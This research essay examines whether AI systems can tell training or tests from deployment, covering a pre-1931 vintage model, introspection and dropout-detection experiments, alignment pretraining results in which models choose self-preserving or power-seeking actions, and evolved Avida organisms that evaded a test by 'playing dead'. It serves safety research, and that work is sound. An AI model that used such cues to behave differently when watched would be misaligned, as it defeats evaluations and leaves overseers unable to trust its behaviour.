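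Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reversed this. Šekrst divided the number of continuations with a first-person claim to be an AI by the number with a third-person mention of one. The ratio rose from 0.065 before post-training to 1.95 after it. The likely source is the fine-tuning dialogues, where the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs at least 2,400 times per billion tokens, compared with about 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for OLMo's pretraining text. The finished assistant was still inconsistent. It called itself a program when Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, but described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts when she asked for a diary entry "as yourself".

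Talkie's claim to be a man is therefore roughly what one would expect from any model that nobody has taught to call itself an AI. It is weak evidence about the effect of removing text about AI, because talkie might have said the same with that text included. The twin's answers would help settle this, as long as both models had the same post-training.

*Who does Talkie say it is?*, a website by Breen, is the nearest thing to a systematic study of talkie's self-descriptions. Breen asks the model "Who are you?" while turning individual neurons up or down. The replies include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. The collection favours strange answers, so it does not measure how common they are. Breen built it on an earlier library for Qwen, a family of modern models, so the method could also test whether self-descriptions are harder to change in a model trained on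 text about AI.

A more formal test would need to define a correct answer carefully. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring criterion called "era self-location", which a model meets by giving a year in the 1800s as its own present. That criterion makes sense for studying whether fine-tuning has given a model a 19th-century persona. But if talkie answered that the year was 1930, it would be giving a character's date, not its own, because the model runs on a server in 2026.

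### The cutoff date in the model's predictions

Talkie does carry information about its cutoff date, even if it cannot report it. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to the model. The measure is bits per byte (BPB), which Luo and colleagues also use:

BPB = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

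Here p(text) is the probability the model assigns to the description, so less probable text scores higher. Talkie's surprise scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoff of each of three vintage models, while the curve for the modern model Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly flat.

Anyone who plots these scores can estimate when a model's training text ends. On the four-step scale, this counts only as discrimination. To work out the date itself, the model would have to detect its own surprise, compare it across many events, and attribute it to the end of its data rather than to the oddness of the events. Reading about AI might help by supplying the idea that models have a cutoff, but the model would still have to make the comparison.

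Talkie also distinguishes its own period from earlier ones only roughly. *Chronologic* (2026) measured how well models write in the style of a given decade and found talkie only modestly good at it. Its writing tended to sound more modern than a randomly chosen passage from the 19th century, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period its training data covers.

### How the present got in

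Talkie's training data contains some information from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can come from misdated modern documents or from new introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues found that a catalogue can also date a journal by its first issue, which let volumes from decades later into their own data. They traced TypewriterLM's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error.

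Leakage seems small. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. It gave correct information beyond what was in the question for 0.9% of them, and it didn't also give the right year in any of those cases. For 719 earlier events, the corresponding figures were 53.3% and 34.5%. But these are averages over historical events of every kind, and one magazine article about "electronic brains" could matter more for self-knowledge than a hundred about the United Nations.

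Digitised text from old books also carries traces of digitisation. Software that reads scanned pages makes errors that no printer would make, and talkie's training text contains many of them. Luo and colleagues mention a smaller vintage model, trained on texts from 19th-century London, that still produces the words "Digitized by Google". A filter for discussion of AI would leave most of these traces in place.

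Post-training gave talkie a more direct connection to modern AI. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's replies to a range of requests, and training pushed talkie towards the replies Claude preferred. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the researchers trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and mention that the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in listicles afterwards.

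This could have affected how talkie describes itself in either of two ways. Claude's preferences may have taught it much of the role of an AI assistant without the name. If the selection favoured conversations that were convincing for the period, it may instead have rewarded talkie for passing as a man. The version without post-training avoids this problem, but it only continues text and is harder to question.

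A little fine-tuning can change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five modern models separately on sets of 1,200 short dialogues, each giving a different account of what "I" refers to. Before this training, the models accepted an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training on dialogues that identified "I" with the model's weights, they did so in 70%. A fair comparison between talkie and its twin would therefore need identical post-training, preferably without a modern assistant as judge or partner.

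TypewriterLM offers a partial template for this. Luo and colleagues allowed each answer to use only words from its historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples, but they could not add modern vocabulary to the answers.

### Modern text without the discussion of AI

Text from before 1931 differs from the web in much more than its treatment of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed a narrower range of text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of modern web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in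 *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the later material. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, here meaning it served aims such as self-preservation or gaining power at the expense of what developers intended. In one question, the model designs its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the questions based on articles about AI safety and 40% of those based on textbooks. The filtered model chose it on 31% and 22%, respectively.

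Guessing would give about 50%, so the filtered model was not simply confused by the questions. Tice and colleagues think a model learns from stories and papers about dangerous AI that AI systems behave this way, and then does so itself. Their other results support this. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the unfiltered training data, making up about 1% of the total, and the misaligned share fell to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51% on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

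Tice and colleagues' result is good evidence that general information about AI can change how a model behaves once it has the role of an AI. It shows much less about whether the model could discover that it has that role, because they told it in the prompt, "You are an AI assistant." The questions gave further hints by mentioning things like training and successor models, and the filter left in enough basic knowledge of AI for the model to understand the label. In terms of the Brad Pitt example, they told the patient his name and then measured how his behaviour depended on the stories he had read about Brad Pitt.

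The pair is still useful because Tice and colleagues released both models, which differ from each other far less than talkie and its twin do. A researcher could drop the sentence about being an AI assistant, rewrite the questions so that they do not reveal this either, and test whether the filtered model is worse than the other at working out what it is.

### What a prompt can put back

Filtering training data does not control what information a model receives later. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models the same size as Tice's. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject, and much of that gap remained after further training on hundreds of millions of tokens about it. But the models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, as a search tool might.

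Talkie shows a modest version of the same ability. It had no stored knowledge of Python, a modern programming language, so Levine and colleagues gave it a few example programs and asked it to write new ones. Its correct solutions were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and Talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

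A model trained without text about AI may therefore still act on a sentence in its prompt that says what it is or why someone is questioning it. This limits how much removing AI research from training data can improve safety. A vintage model might fail to identify itself because it lacks the concept of a language model, or because it cannot apply that concept to itself. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by adding a short description of language models to the prompt, without telling the model that it is one.

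### The missing experiment

Researchers could run the experiment by giving talkie and its twin the same two kinds of task, first without post-training and then after identical fine-tuning on historical answers.

The discrimination task needs a form that makes sense in 1930. One possibility is to ask whether the person who wrote a question already knows the answer. Examiners do, and people who write to a newspaper for advice usually do not. The experimenters would write new questions of both kinds and vary their format and authorship independently of their purpose, for the reasons that Devbunova's experiment made clear. A probe on each model's activations, and the model's own ratings, would each give an AUROC. The twin may be better at classifying text in general, so each model would also do a control task of similar difficulty, such as telling advertisements from news. With A for the AUROC,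 the part of the gap that is specific to recognising tests is

G = [A(twin, tests) − A(talkie, tests)] − [A(twin, control) − A(talkie, control)]

To test self-location, the experimenters would ask each model to predict facts about itself that would be false of a human correspondent, such as whether it will remember the conversation tomorrow, or whether it would give a hundred slightly different replies if asked the same question a hundred times. They would use three prompts. The first would give no explanation, and the second would describe language models in the vocabulary of 1930 without saying that the reader is one. The third would tell the model that it is a language model, to check that it can use the fact once it has it.

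The answers would need to be specific, since a model can learn to recite that it is an AI. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that even deployed models lack the self-knowledge to describe how their behaviour differs from that of other models. A useful check would be to have each twin predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. If the modern model predicts talkie's behaviour at least as well as talkie does, talkie's answers probably reflect general reasoning about machines.

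| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| G is close to zero, and both models recognise tests | Discrimination does not depend on text about AI |
| G is clearly above zero | Text about AI, or something else in modern prose, helps models recognise tests |
| The twin locates itself unaided, and talkie does so after the general description | Talkie lacked the concept but could make the inference |
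| The twin locates itself, and talkie succeeds only when told outright | Talkie cannot make the inference, perhaps because it is the weaker reasoner |
| Talkie locates itself with no explanation | Text about AI is unnecessary, unless leaked text or post-training gave it the answer |
| Neither model locates itself unaided | The models are too weak to show whether the text matters |

A difference between the twins would be hard to attribute to text about AI alone. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff date, and talkie's corpus also differs from the web in subject, style and transcription errors. Running the same tasks on Tice's pair would help because those models share almost all their data. If a gap appeared in both pairs, it would more probably come from the discussion of AI. If it appeared only between talkie and its twin,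 it could come from basic knowledge of AI, which Tice's filter kept, or from something unrelated to AI.

At their present size, both twins might well pass the discrimination task, since templates alone can separate many tests from ordinary use. They might also fail to locate themselves unaided, as even OLMo's finished assistant wrote its diary as a human. A larger vintage model would give a fairer test of self-location. Levine and colleagues said in April that they were training a GPT-3-level one, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

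## Can a network detect training conditions from its own internal signals?

Filtering out text about AI changes only the data a model is trained on. Activity inside the network can also differ between training and ordinary use, regardless of what the input is about. A protein model or a chess program could therefore contain this kind of evidence as easily as a chatbot.

Some of these differences come from standard engineering. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with statistics from the current batch of examples during training and with stored averages afterwards. Developers often run a finished model at lower numerical precision than they used to train it. Dropout may be the clearest case. It adds randomness to a network during training, and developers switch it off when training ends.

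### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero, so that the network learns not to depend too heavily on any one of them. If h is an activation and p is the dropout rate, the new value is

h′ = m × h / (1 − p)

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average at h. Gaussian noise instead adds a random number to each activation:

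h′ = h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets how widely the numbers spread.

Dropout and noise both leave the average activation unchanged, but their other statistics differ. Noise has the same variance, σ², everywhere. Dropout has variance h² × p / (1 − p), where h is the activation and p is the dropout rate, so it disturbs large activations more than small ones. It also sets some activations to exactly zero. A simple probe should therefore be able to tell the two apart. It is less obvious that a model could do so itself and say which was which.

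Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They used eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They applied dropout or noise in every layer, but only while the model processed one chosen sentence of a prompt. The model then answered a question with two options. According to the models' technical reports, none was trained with either disturbance.

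### Noticing a disturbance

In the easiest task, the prompt contained two copies of a sentence, and the model had to say which one the researchers had disturbed. Guessing would score 50%. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models scored around 80% or more, and most reached 100%. Most still scored 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long.

A model might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences on different topics, disturbed one sentence in each pair, and asked models an easy question about them, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer about half the time, so a model that always chose it would score about 50%. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still get at least 95% of the easy questions right.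 For Qwen3-32B, this range ran from a dropout rate of 0.18 to 0.54. The remaining experiments stayed within these ranges.

When the disturbed copy came second, most models assigned it a higher probability than an undisturbed copy in the same position. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that disturbing a sentence makes it less probable to the model, which then picks the less probable sentence.

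The next task removed the comparison by giving the model a single sentence and asking whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, though Llama, Olmo and Gemma did less well. The disturbances did not simply make the models answer "yes" to any question. When asked instead something like whether an English sentence was in French, no model wrongly answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

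Olmo's public checkpoints again give some evidence of where the ability comes from. The base model could already locate the disturbed sentence almost perfectly when the researchers compared only its scores for the two answer letters. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose towards the end, well after the model had learned to answer the easy questions about topics. So a model can acquire this ability just by learning to predict text, without dropout, noise or training as an assistant. But the base model's training data included text about AI, and a model must know enough language to understand the question.

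The same base model did no better than chance when it answered yes or no about a single sentence. After supervised fine-tuning, it said "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger. Preference training then made it say "no" more often, including to questions with no right answer, such as how a hidden coin had landed. Much of what changed after pretraining may therefore have been how readily the model said "yes", and yes-or-no answers can easily understate what a network detects.

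### Naming the disturbance

Detecting a disturbance is easier than identifying it. In the hardest task, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one sentence and asked the model whether they had used dropout or noise. Most models were above chance on average, but they often became less accurate as the disturbance grew stronger, which is hard to explain if they really recognized it. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as the strength increased for both dropout and noise.

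Even then, Qwen3-32B was heavily biased towards answering "dropout". It was right about dropout in 95.8% of trials at the lowest strength and 99.0% at the highest, but its accuracy on noise rose only from 4.4% to 14.5%. Its average accuracy at the highest strengths was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the labels to "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same as "dropout" and "noise", removed most of the bias, and accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. The researchers tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern in either Qwen model. This is fairly good evidence that the words' meanings mattered.

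Three of the models also learned to tell dropout from noise using labelled examples in the prompt, passing 75% accuracy on average as the number of examples grew. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near chance. Qwen3-32B did better when dropout and noise were both strong than when both were weak, so it was not just learning which disturbance was stronger.

Fornasiere and colleagues then swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". If the models had only been learning arbitrary names for two internal signals, the swap should have made no difference. Both Qwen models still learned the swapped labels, but less well than the correct ones. Something they had learned in training apparently made the correct labels easier to learn.

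Qwen's training text presumably describes dropout many times, but no one had applied it to the network before these experiments. The prompts helped a little, since at least one version described dropout as "random neuron dropping". The model still had to match that description to a change in its own activations, and Fornasiere and colleagues cannot fully explain how it did so.

### Injected concepts and the dispute over introspection

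An older line of experiments inserts something meaningful, unlike dropout or noise, and its results are more contested. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for a word such as "bread", subtracted their average activations for other words, and added the difference back while the models answered a prompt unrelated to the word. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the models noticed one.

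At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading its own answer. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a larger size.

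Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-location. He put an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered no. If he had also injected the matching concept at an earlier point in the conversation, it answered yes more often. The model seems to have checked the output against its own earlier activations, which would help a model recognise a test in which someone else has written part of its answer.

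Lindsey suggests that the models may notice injected thoughts through a general mechanism for detecting anomalies. Later work supports at least part of this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones, possibly because the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards the word. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar gap in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61% of injections and correctly named 3.3%.

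Some of these reports are not about the model's own state. At many layers, the Qwen model that Lederman and Mahowald tested was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same layer, so the tendency to make such claims explains only part of the effect.

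Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a more basic objection. An injection always makes the model's state unusual, so a correct report could mean that the model detected a change to its activations or just that it detected something odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials too. Given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

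Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large could pass the original test. They conclude that the experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own representations, but they do not conclude that models lack it. Even the weaker reading is interesting for situational awareness, because a general sense that something is odd could be a useful cue. That cue would be less specific, though, since a strange prompt could trigger it as easily as a researcher altering the activations.

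The same objection applies to the first two LawZero tasks, which a model could pass just by noticing something odd. It is weaker for the naming task, because dropout and noise are both odd and noticing that would not distinguish them. Qwen3-32B failed to separate an injected concept from a manipulative prompt but had some success separating dropout from noise. These abilities may be narrow and unrelated, in which case success with one disturbance would not reliably predict success with another.

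Post-training seems to matter more for reporting injected concepts than for locating dropout. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In Olmo, reliable reports appeared only with preference training. They traced the reliable reports in Gemma to a two-stage circuit. One set of internal features responds to unusual activity in many directions, and together these features suppress a second set that otherwise makes the model answer "no". The second set showed this behavior only weakly in the base model, so post-training probably changed more than the style of the model's answers. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

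Developers can also train the ability directly. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report injected vectors, and the best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training. The training did not help the models resist the injections, and on some tests it made them easier to steer.

### From a disturbance to "I am being trained"

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that dropout could give a model a form of training awareness that does not depend on its input. This would differ from the ability Anthropic has reported in its recent models to distinguish the training and deployment distributions. To have this awareness, a model would have to respond to dropout, recognise it as dropout, know that developers use it in training but not afterwards, and conclude that it is being trained now. In the experiments, all eight models responded to dropout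 and two showed some ability to recognise it. The researchers did not ask any model whether it was in training.

On the four-step scale, responding to the disturbance is discrimination. The word "dropout" comes from machine learning, and the fact that dropout belongs to training comes from textbooks and papers, not from the zeros themselves. So the internal signal might replace the clues in a prompt, but a language model still needs text about AI to know what the signal means.

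The signal may also often be missing. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that dropout made language models worse when they saw each document only once, and they describe a recent trend towards leaving it out of large-scale pretraining. Some large models are exceptions, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which Fornasiere and colleagues cite as using ordinary dropout. Dropout also remains useful for small networks that would otherwise memorise limited data, as Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* for language models with under 100 million weights. Many narrow systems are small and learn from limited data, so they may be more likely than a leading chatbot to have this signal.

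A model that recognised Gaussian noise might more reasonably conclude that someone was testing it than that it was in training. Researchers sometimes add noise to a finished model to check for hallucinations, or to its weights to find out whether it is underperforming on purpose.

Dropout is also probably harder to recognise in real training than in the LawZero setup. The researchers disturbed one sentence and left the rest of the prompt clean, so the model always had something to compare it with. In training, dropout usually affects every position at once. It is also the normal condition for a network that has always been trained with it. If anything, the absence of dropout after training would be unusual for such a network, but no training example taught it to react to that. Fornasiere and colleagues list models trained with dropout as a priority for future work.

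Text can also affect whether a model reports what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then stopped and asked the model about the injection. With no further information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. When it was also given a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The middle layers showed signs of detection even when the final answer was "no", so the document may mainly have helped the model express information it already had.

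The document did not necessarily teach the model how to introspect. When a vaguer question asked whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length gave the highest accuracy, 84%. The document also lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise as large as their concept vectors barely changed the model's answers, which seems to conflict with the LawZero results. However, they asked about an injected concept, and noise is not a concept, so "no" was arguably the right answer.

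Researchers could separate detecting a signal from knowing its name by running the swapped-label test on talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and on its modern twin. If the advantage of the correct labels comes from text about neural networks, the twin should learn the correct labels faster than the swapped ones, and talkie should learn both at the same rate. Talkie might still locate the disturbed sentence accurately.

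### Testing a network that has no language

A network without language could learn to associate a signal with something that happens alongside it, even though it could not call the signal "dropout". Similarly, a dog that has never heard the word "vet" can learn that the carrier means a trip there. It is unclear whether a network would treat the signal as evidence of some wider condition or only learn a separate response to it.

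For a model that only predicts sequences, such as a protein model, researchers could apply dropout to the first half of a sequence and train a probe on activations from the second half. Probing the first half would prove little, since any classifier could detect the zeros that dropout creates. An untrained network would provide a baseline, because dropout in the first half affects later activations even without training. If the probe were more accurate on the trained network, that network would have learned to preserve information about the dropout, though perhaps only by accident.

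A better experiment would use an agent that can act on what it detects. Suppose a small network learns to move through simulated mazes that contain shortcuts and keys. Using either one loses points in half of the episodes and earns points in the other half. The mazes look identical, but the researchers apply dropout only in the penalized episodes. If the agent learns to avoid shortcuts and keys only under dropout, it can use an internal signal to predict consequences. The researchers would train other agents with dropout only in the rewarded episodes, in case dropout simply makes an agent clumsy or timid.

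This could still be two separate habits, so the next stage would introduce Gaussian noise as a new signal. The agent would practise in mazes with shortcuts but no keys, where shortcuts cost points under noise and earn points otherwise. The researchers would then freeze its weights and put the keys back. An agent that had only learned to avoid shortcuts under noise would keep taking keys. An agent that had come to treat noise as another sign of a strict episode would leave them, although nobody had ever penalised it for taking a key under noise. For each agent, the researchers would calculate

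T = P(takes key | no disturbance) − P(takes key | noise)

and compare the average with that of agents for which noise had made no difference to the cost of shortcuts. A clearly higher T in the first group would be evidence of process inference, since the agent would be using a hidden condition to predict rewards that it had not yet seen under noise.

The agent would still not know that it was being trained. It could treat a strict episode as just another condition of its environment, like bad weather. To get closer to training awareness, researchers could keep the rewards the same in every episode and apply dropout only in episodes after which they update the agent's weights. This is roughly how dropout is used in practice, but it makes the results hard to interpret. Training would correct only the agent's behaviour under dropout, so the agent might behave differently without dropout simply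 because that behaviour was never corrected. The researchers would need to see the agent give up reward under dropout in a way that made sense only as an attempt to influence its later weights. Whether training would ever favour such behaviour is a separate question from whether the network can detect dropout.

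## What do agents trained in games and simulators learn about their training?

A system can come to behave differently in a test without learning from any text. The clearest case is more than twenty years old and involves no neural network. It comes from Avida, software in which short programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. Avida gives the organisms numbers, and an organism that performs a useful calculation on them, such as adding two together, runs faster and so leaves more copies.

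### The organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The speed bonus got in the way, because the organisms were also evolving to copy themselves faster. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, he tried to weed out every mutation that raised an organism's copying rate:

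1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in an isolated test environment.
2. It gave the mutant some input numbers and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
4. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Ofria expected copying rates to stay flat, and they did at first, but then they started to rise. He eventually found that every test used the same input numbers, whereas the numbers in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test numbers. They passed the test and then, in the main environment, copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

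No organism had to work out how to survive the test. Random mutations changed the programs, and some made an organism's behaviour depend on its input. The test killed mutants that earned the speed bonus on every input, but mutants that earned it on everything except the test numbers survived, and their descendants spread.

Ofria's own account in the magazine Discover (2005) differs on one point. He says the organisms stopped processing numbers, which would have lost them the speed bonus, but he does not mention that they stopped copying. Either response would have saved them from deletion, because the system only deleted mutants that were faster than their parents.

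Ofria then drew the test numbers at random from the same distribution the main environment used. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of showing no improvement in the test. If it passed, it copied itself faster in the main environment, and the system did not test its copies again unless they mutated. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

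With fixed test numbers, the organisms achieved discrimination, the lowest of the four steps. They also fit Ferrara's definition of an emergent defeat device, since nobody wrote the rule that switched their behaviour. With random numbers, they did not achieve even discrimination, because they behaved the same way in both environments. The test failed because it sampled their behaviour only once, and that behaviour varied by chance. A misleading test result therefore does not by itself show that a system recognised the test.

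Lehman and colleagues compare the test to a predator, and Ofria talks about the organisms as if they had decided to play dead. The predator comparison works if one remembers how little an animal needs to know. An insect can freeze when a shadow passes over it without having any concept of a bird.

The story is a researcher's recollection, one of 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions. The researcher does not say how many populations evolved the trick or which instructions detected the test numbers. But the 2005 magazine account agrees on the main points, and the explanation requires only mutation and selection.

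Lehman and colleagues describe another system that exploited its experimenters' habits. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The most successful networks ignored almost everything they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by remembering only whether the last object was food and treating the next one as the opposite. Its behaviour matched a fact about how people had set up the experiment, but this falls short of process inference, because the network could follow the pattern without any model of what produced it.

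### Inferring what the simulator hides

In some test environments, the agent can see which condition it is in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small puzzles for reinforcement learning agents, includes one in which a marker appears in half of the episodes to represent a supervisor. An agent that steps on a yellow tile loses 30 points if the marker is there and nothing if it is not. The agent is supposed to behave the same way in both cases, but it can earn more reward by behaving differently. Only the researchers know that the marker stands for a supervisor. An agent that responds to the marker has learned to discriminate between episodes using a feature of the grid that predicts a penalty.

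More often, the input doesn't identify the condition, and the agent has to infer it from the results of its actions, which requires some kind of memory. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a network that OpenAI trained in a simulator to manipulate a cube with a human-like hand. The simulator varied the physics between episodes, including the size and mass of the cube, the strength of gravity and the length of each time step. The researchers never gave the network these values, but it had a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it carried forward and updated at every step, which served as short-term memory. After training, the weights stayed fixed and only this memory changed as the hand moved.

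In 10,000 simulated trials, the robot hand took longest on its first flip of the cube, and its time per flip gradually fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the next flips were slower again, although the physics had not changed. When they changed the physics and left the memory alone, the hand slowed down and was also more likely to fail, probably because it was still acting on its estimate of the old physics.

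The researchers then trained probes on the memory to predict whether each physical property was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than chance. Within seconds, their accuracy passed 80% for some properties, including the size of the cube. It stayed between 50% and 60% for mass, which probably matters less when a hand turns the cube slowly and carefully. A network that learned to toss a block around carried more information about mass.

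A more detailed probe divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal parts, so a pure guess would leave 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and then levelled off at 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four sizes. The hand could presumably have measured the cube more precisely, but the researchers conclude that the network stored only as much as it needed to act well. The same probably applies to facts about training, so an agent might receive plenty of evidence that it is in training and keep none of it if the evidence doesn't affect what it should do next.

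More varied training made the memory more informative. Four networks learned the block task in increasingly varied simulations. After 4.8 seconds, a probe could read the size of the block with 68% accuracy in the network with the least varied training and 83% in the network with the most varied.

This is process inference, since the network estimated hidden features of the process that generated its inputs. But that process was the simulated physics, not the training. Gravity in the simulator varied across episodes, from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. A physicist who remembered earlier episodes would find this variation suspicious, but the network began each episode with an empty memory, so it could not compare one episode's gravity with another's.

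The network's move from the simulator to a physical hand was also a move from training to deployment, and its performance dropped. On the block task, the best version averaged 46.7 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. The network's memory may well have carried some trace of the change, but the published probes used only simulated episodes, so they cannot show whether it did. Even if it did, the network had been trained to adapt to unfamiliar physics, and it may have processed the real hand as just another unusual set of physical properties.

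### The same inference in numbers

The robot hand starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down as evidence comes in, roughly as a statistician would recommend. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why ordinary training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. They consider an agent with memory that trains on many tasks. Before each episode, the training program draws a hidden setting θ, such as the bias of a coin, with probability P(θ). The agent then sees a series of observations x₁, x₂, … and has to predict each one from those before it. Its penalty is −log π(xₜ), where π(xₜ) is the probability it gave to the observation that occurred.

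The network never sees θ, and the penalty depends only on the observations. To minimise the average penalty, it has to hedge across all the settings that could have produced what it has seen so far. The best possible prediction is

π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ P(θ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | θ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every setting θ. The first factor is the probability of that setting given the evidence, and the second is what that setting predicts. This is exactly the prediction that Bayes' rule gives. A network that trains well enough will approximate it, whether or not it carries out anything that looks like Bayes' rule inside.

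If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the chance of heads after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2). After three heads in four tosses, for example, it is 4/6. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so a predictor only has to remember these two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid very similar to the one the two counts would produce.

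Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more widely in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, in which an agent had to find out which of two slot machines paid better. All the tasks were simple enough for them to calculate the ideal strategy, and the trained networks behaved almost identically to that strategy. They also trained a mapping from the ideal strategy's records to the networks' memory states, and the mapped states led to nearly the same outputs. Similar memory states alone would have been weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well on that measure. The tasks were tiny, with 20 steps each, and a large agent in a complicated world might fall much further short of the ideal.

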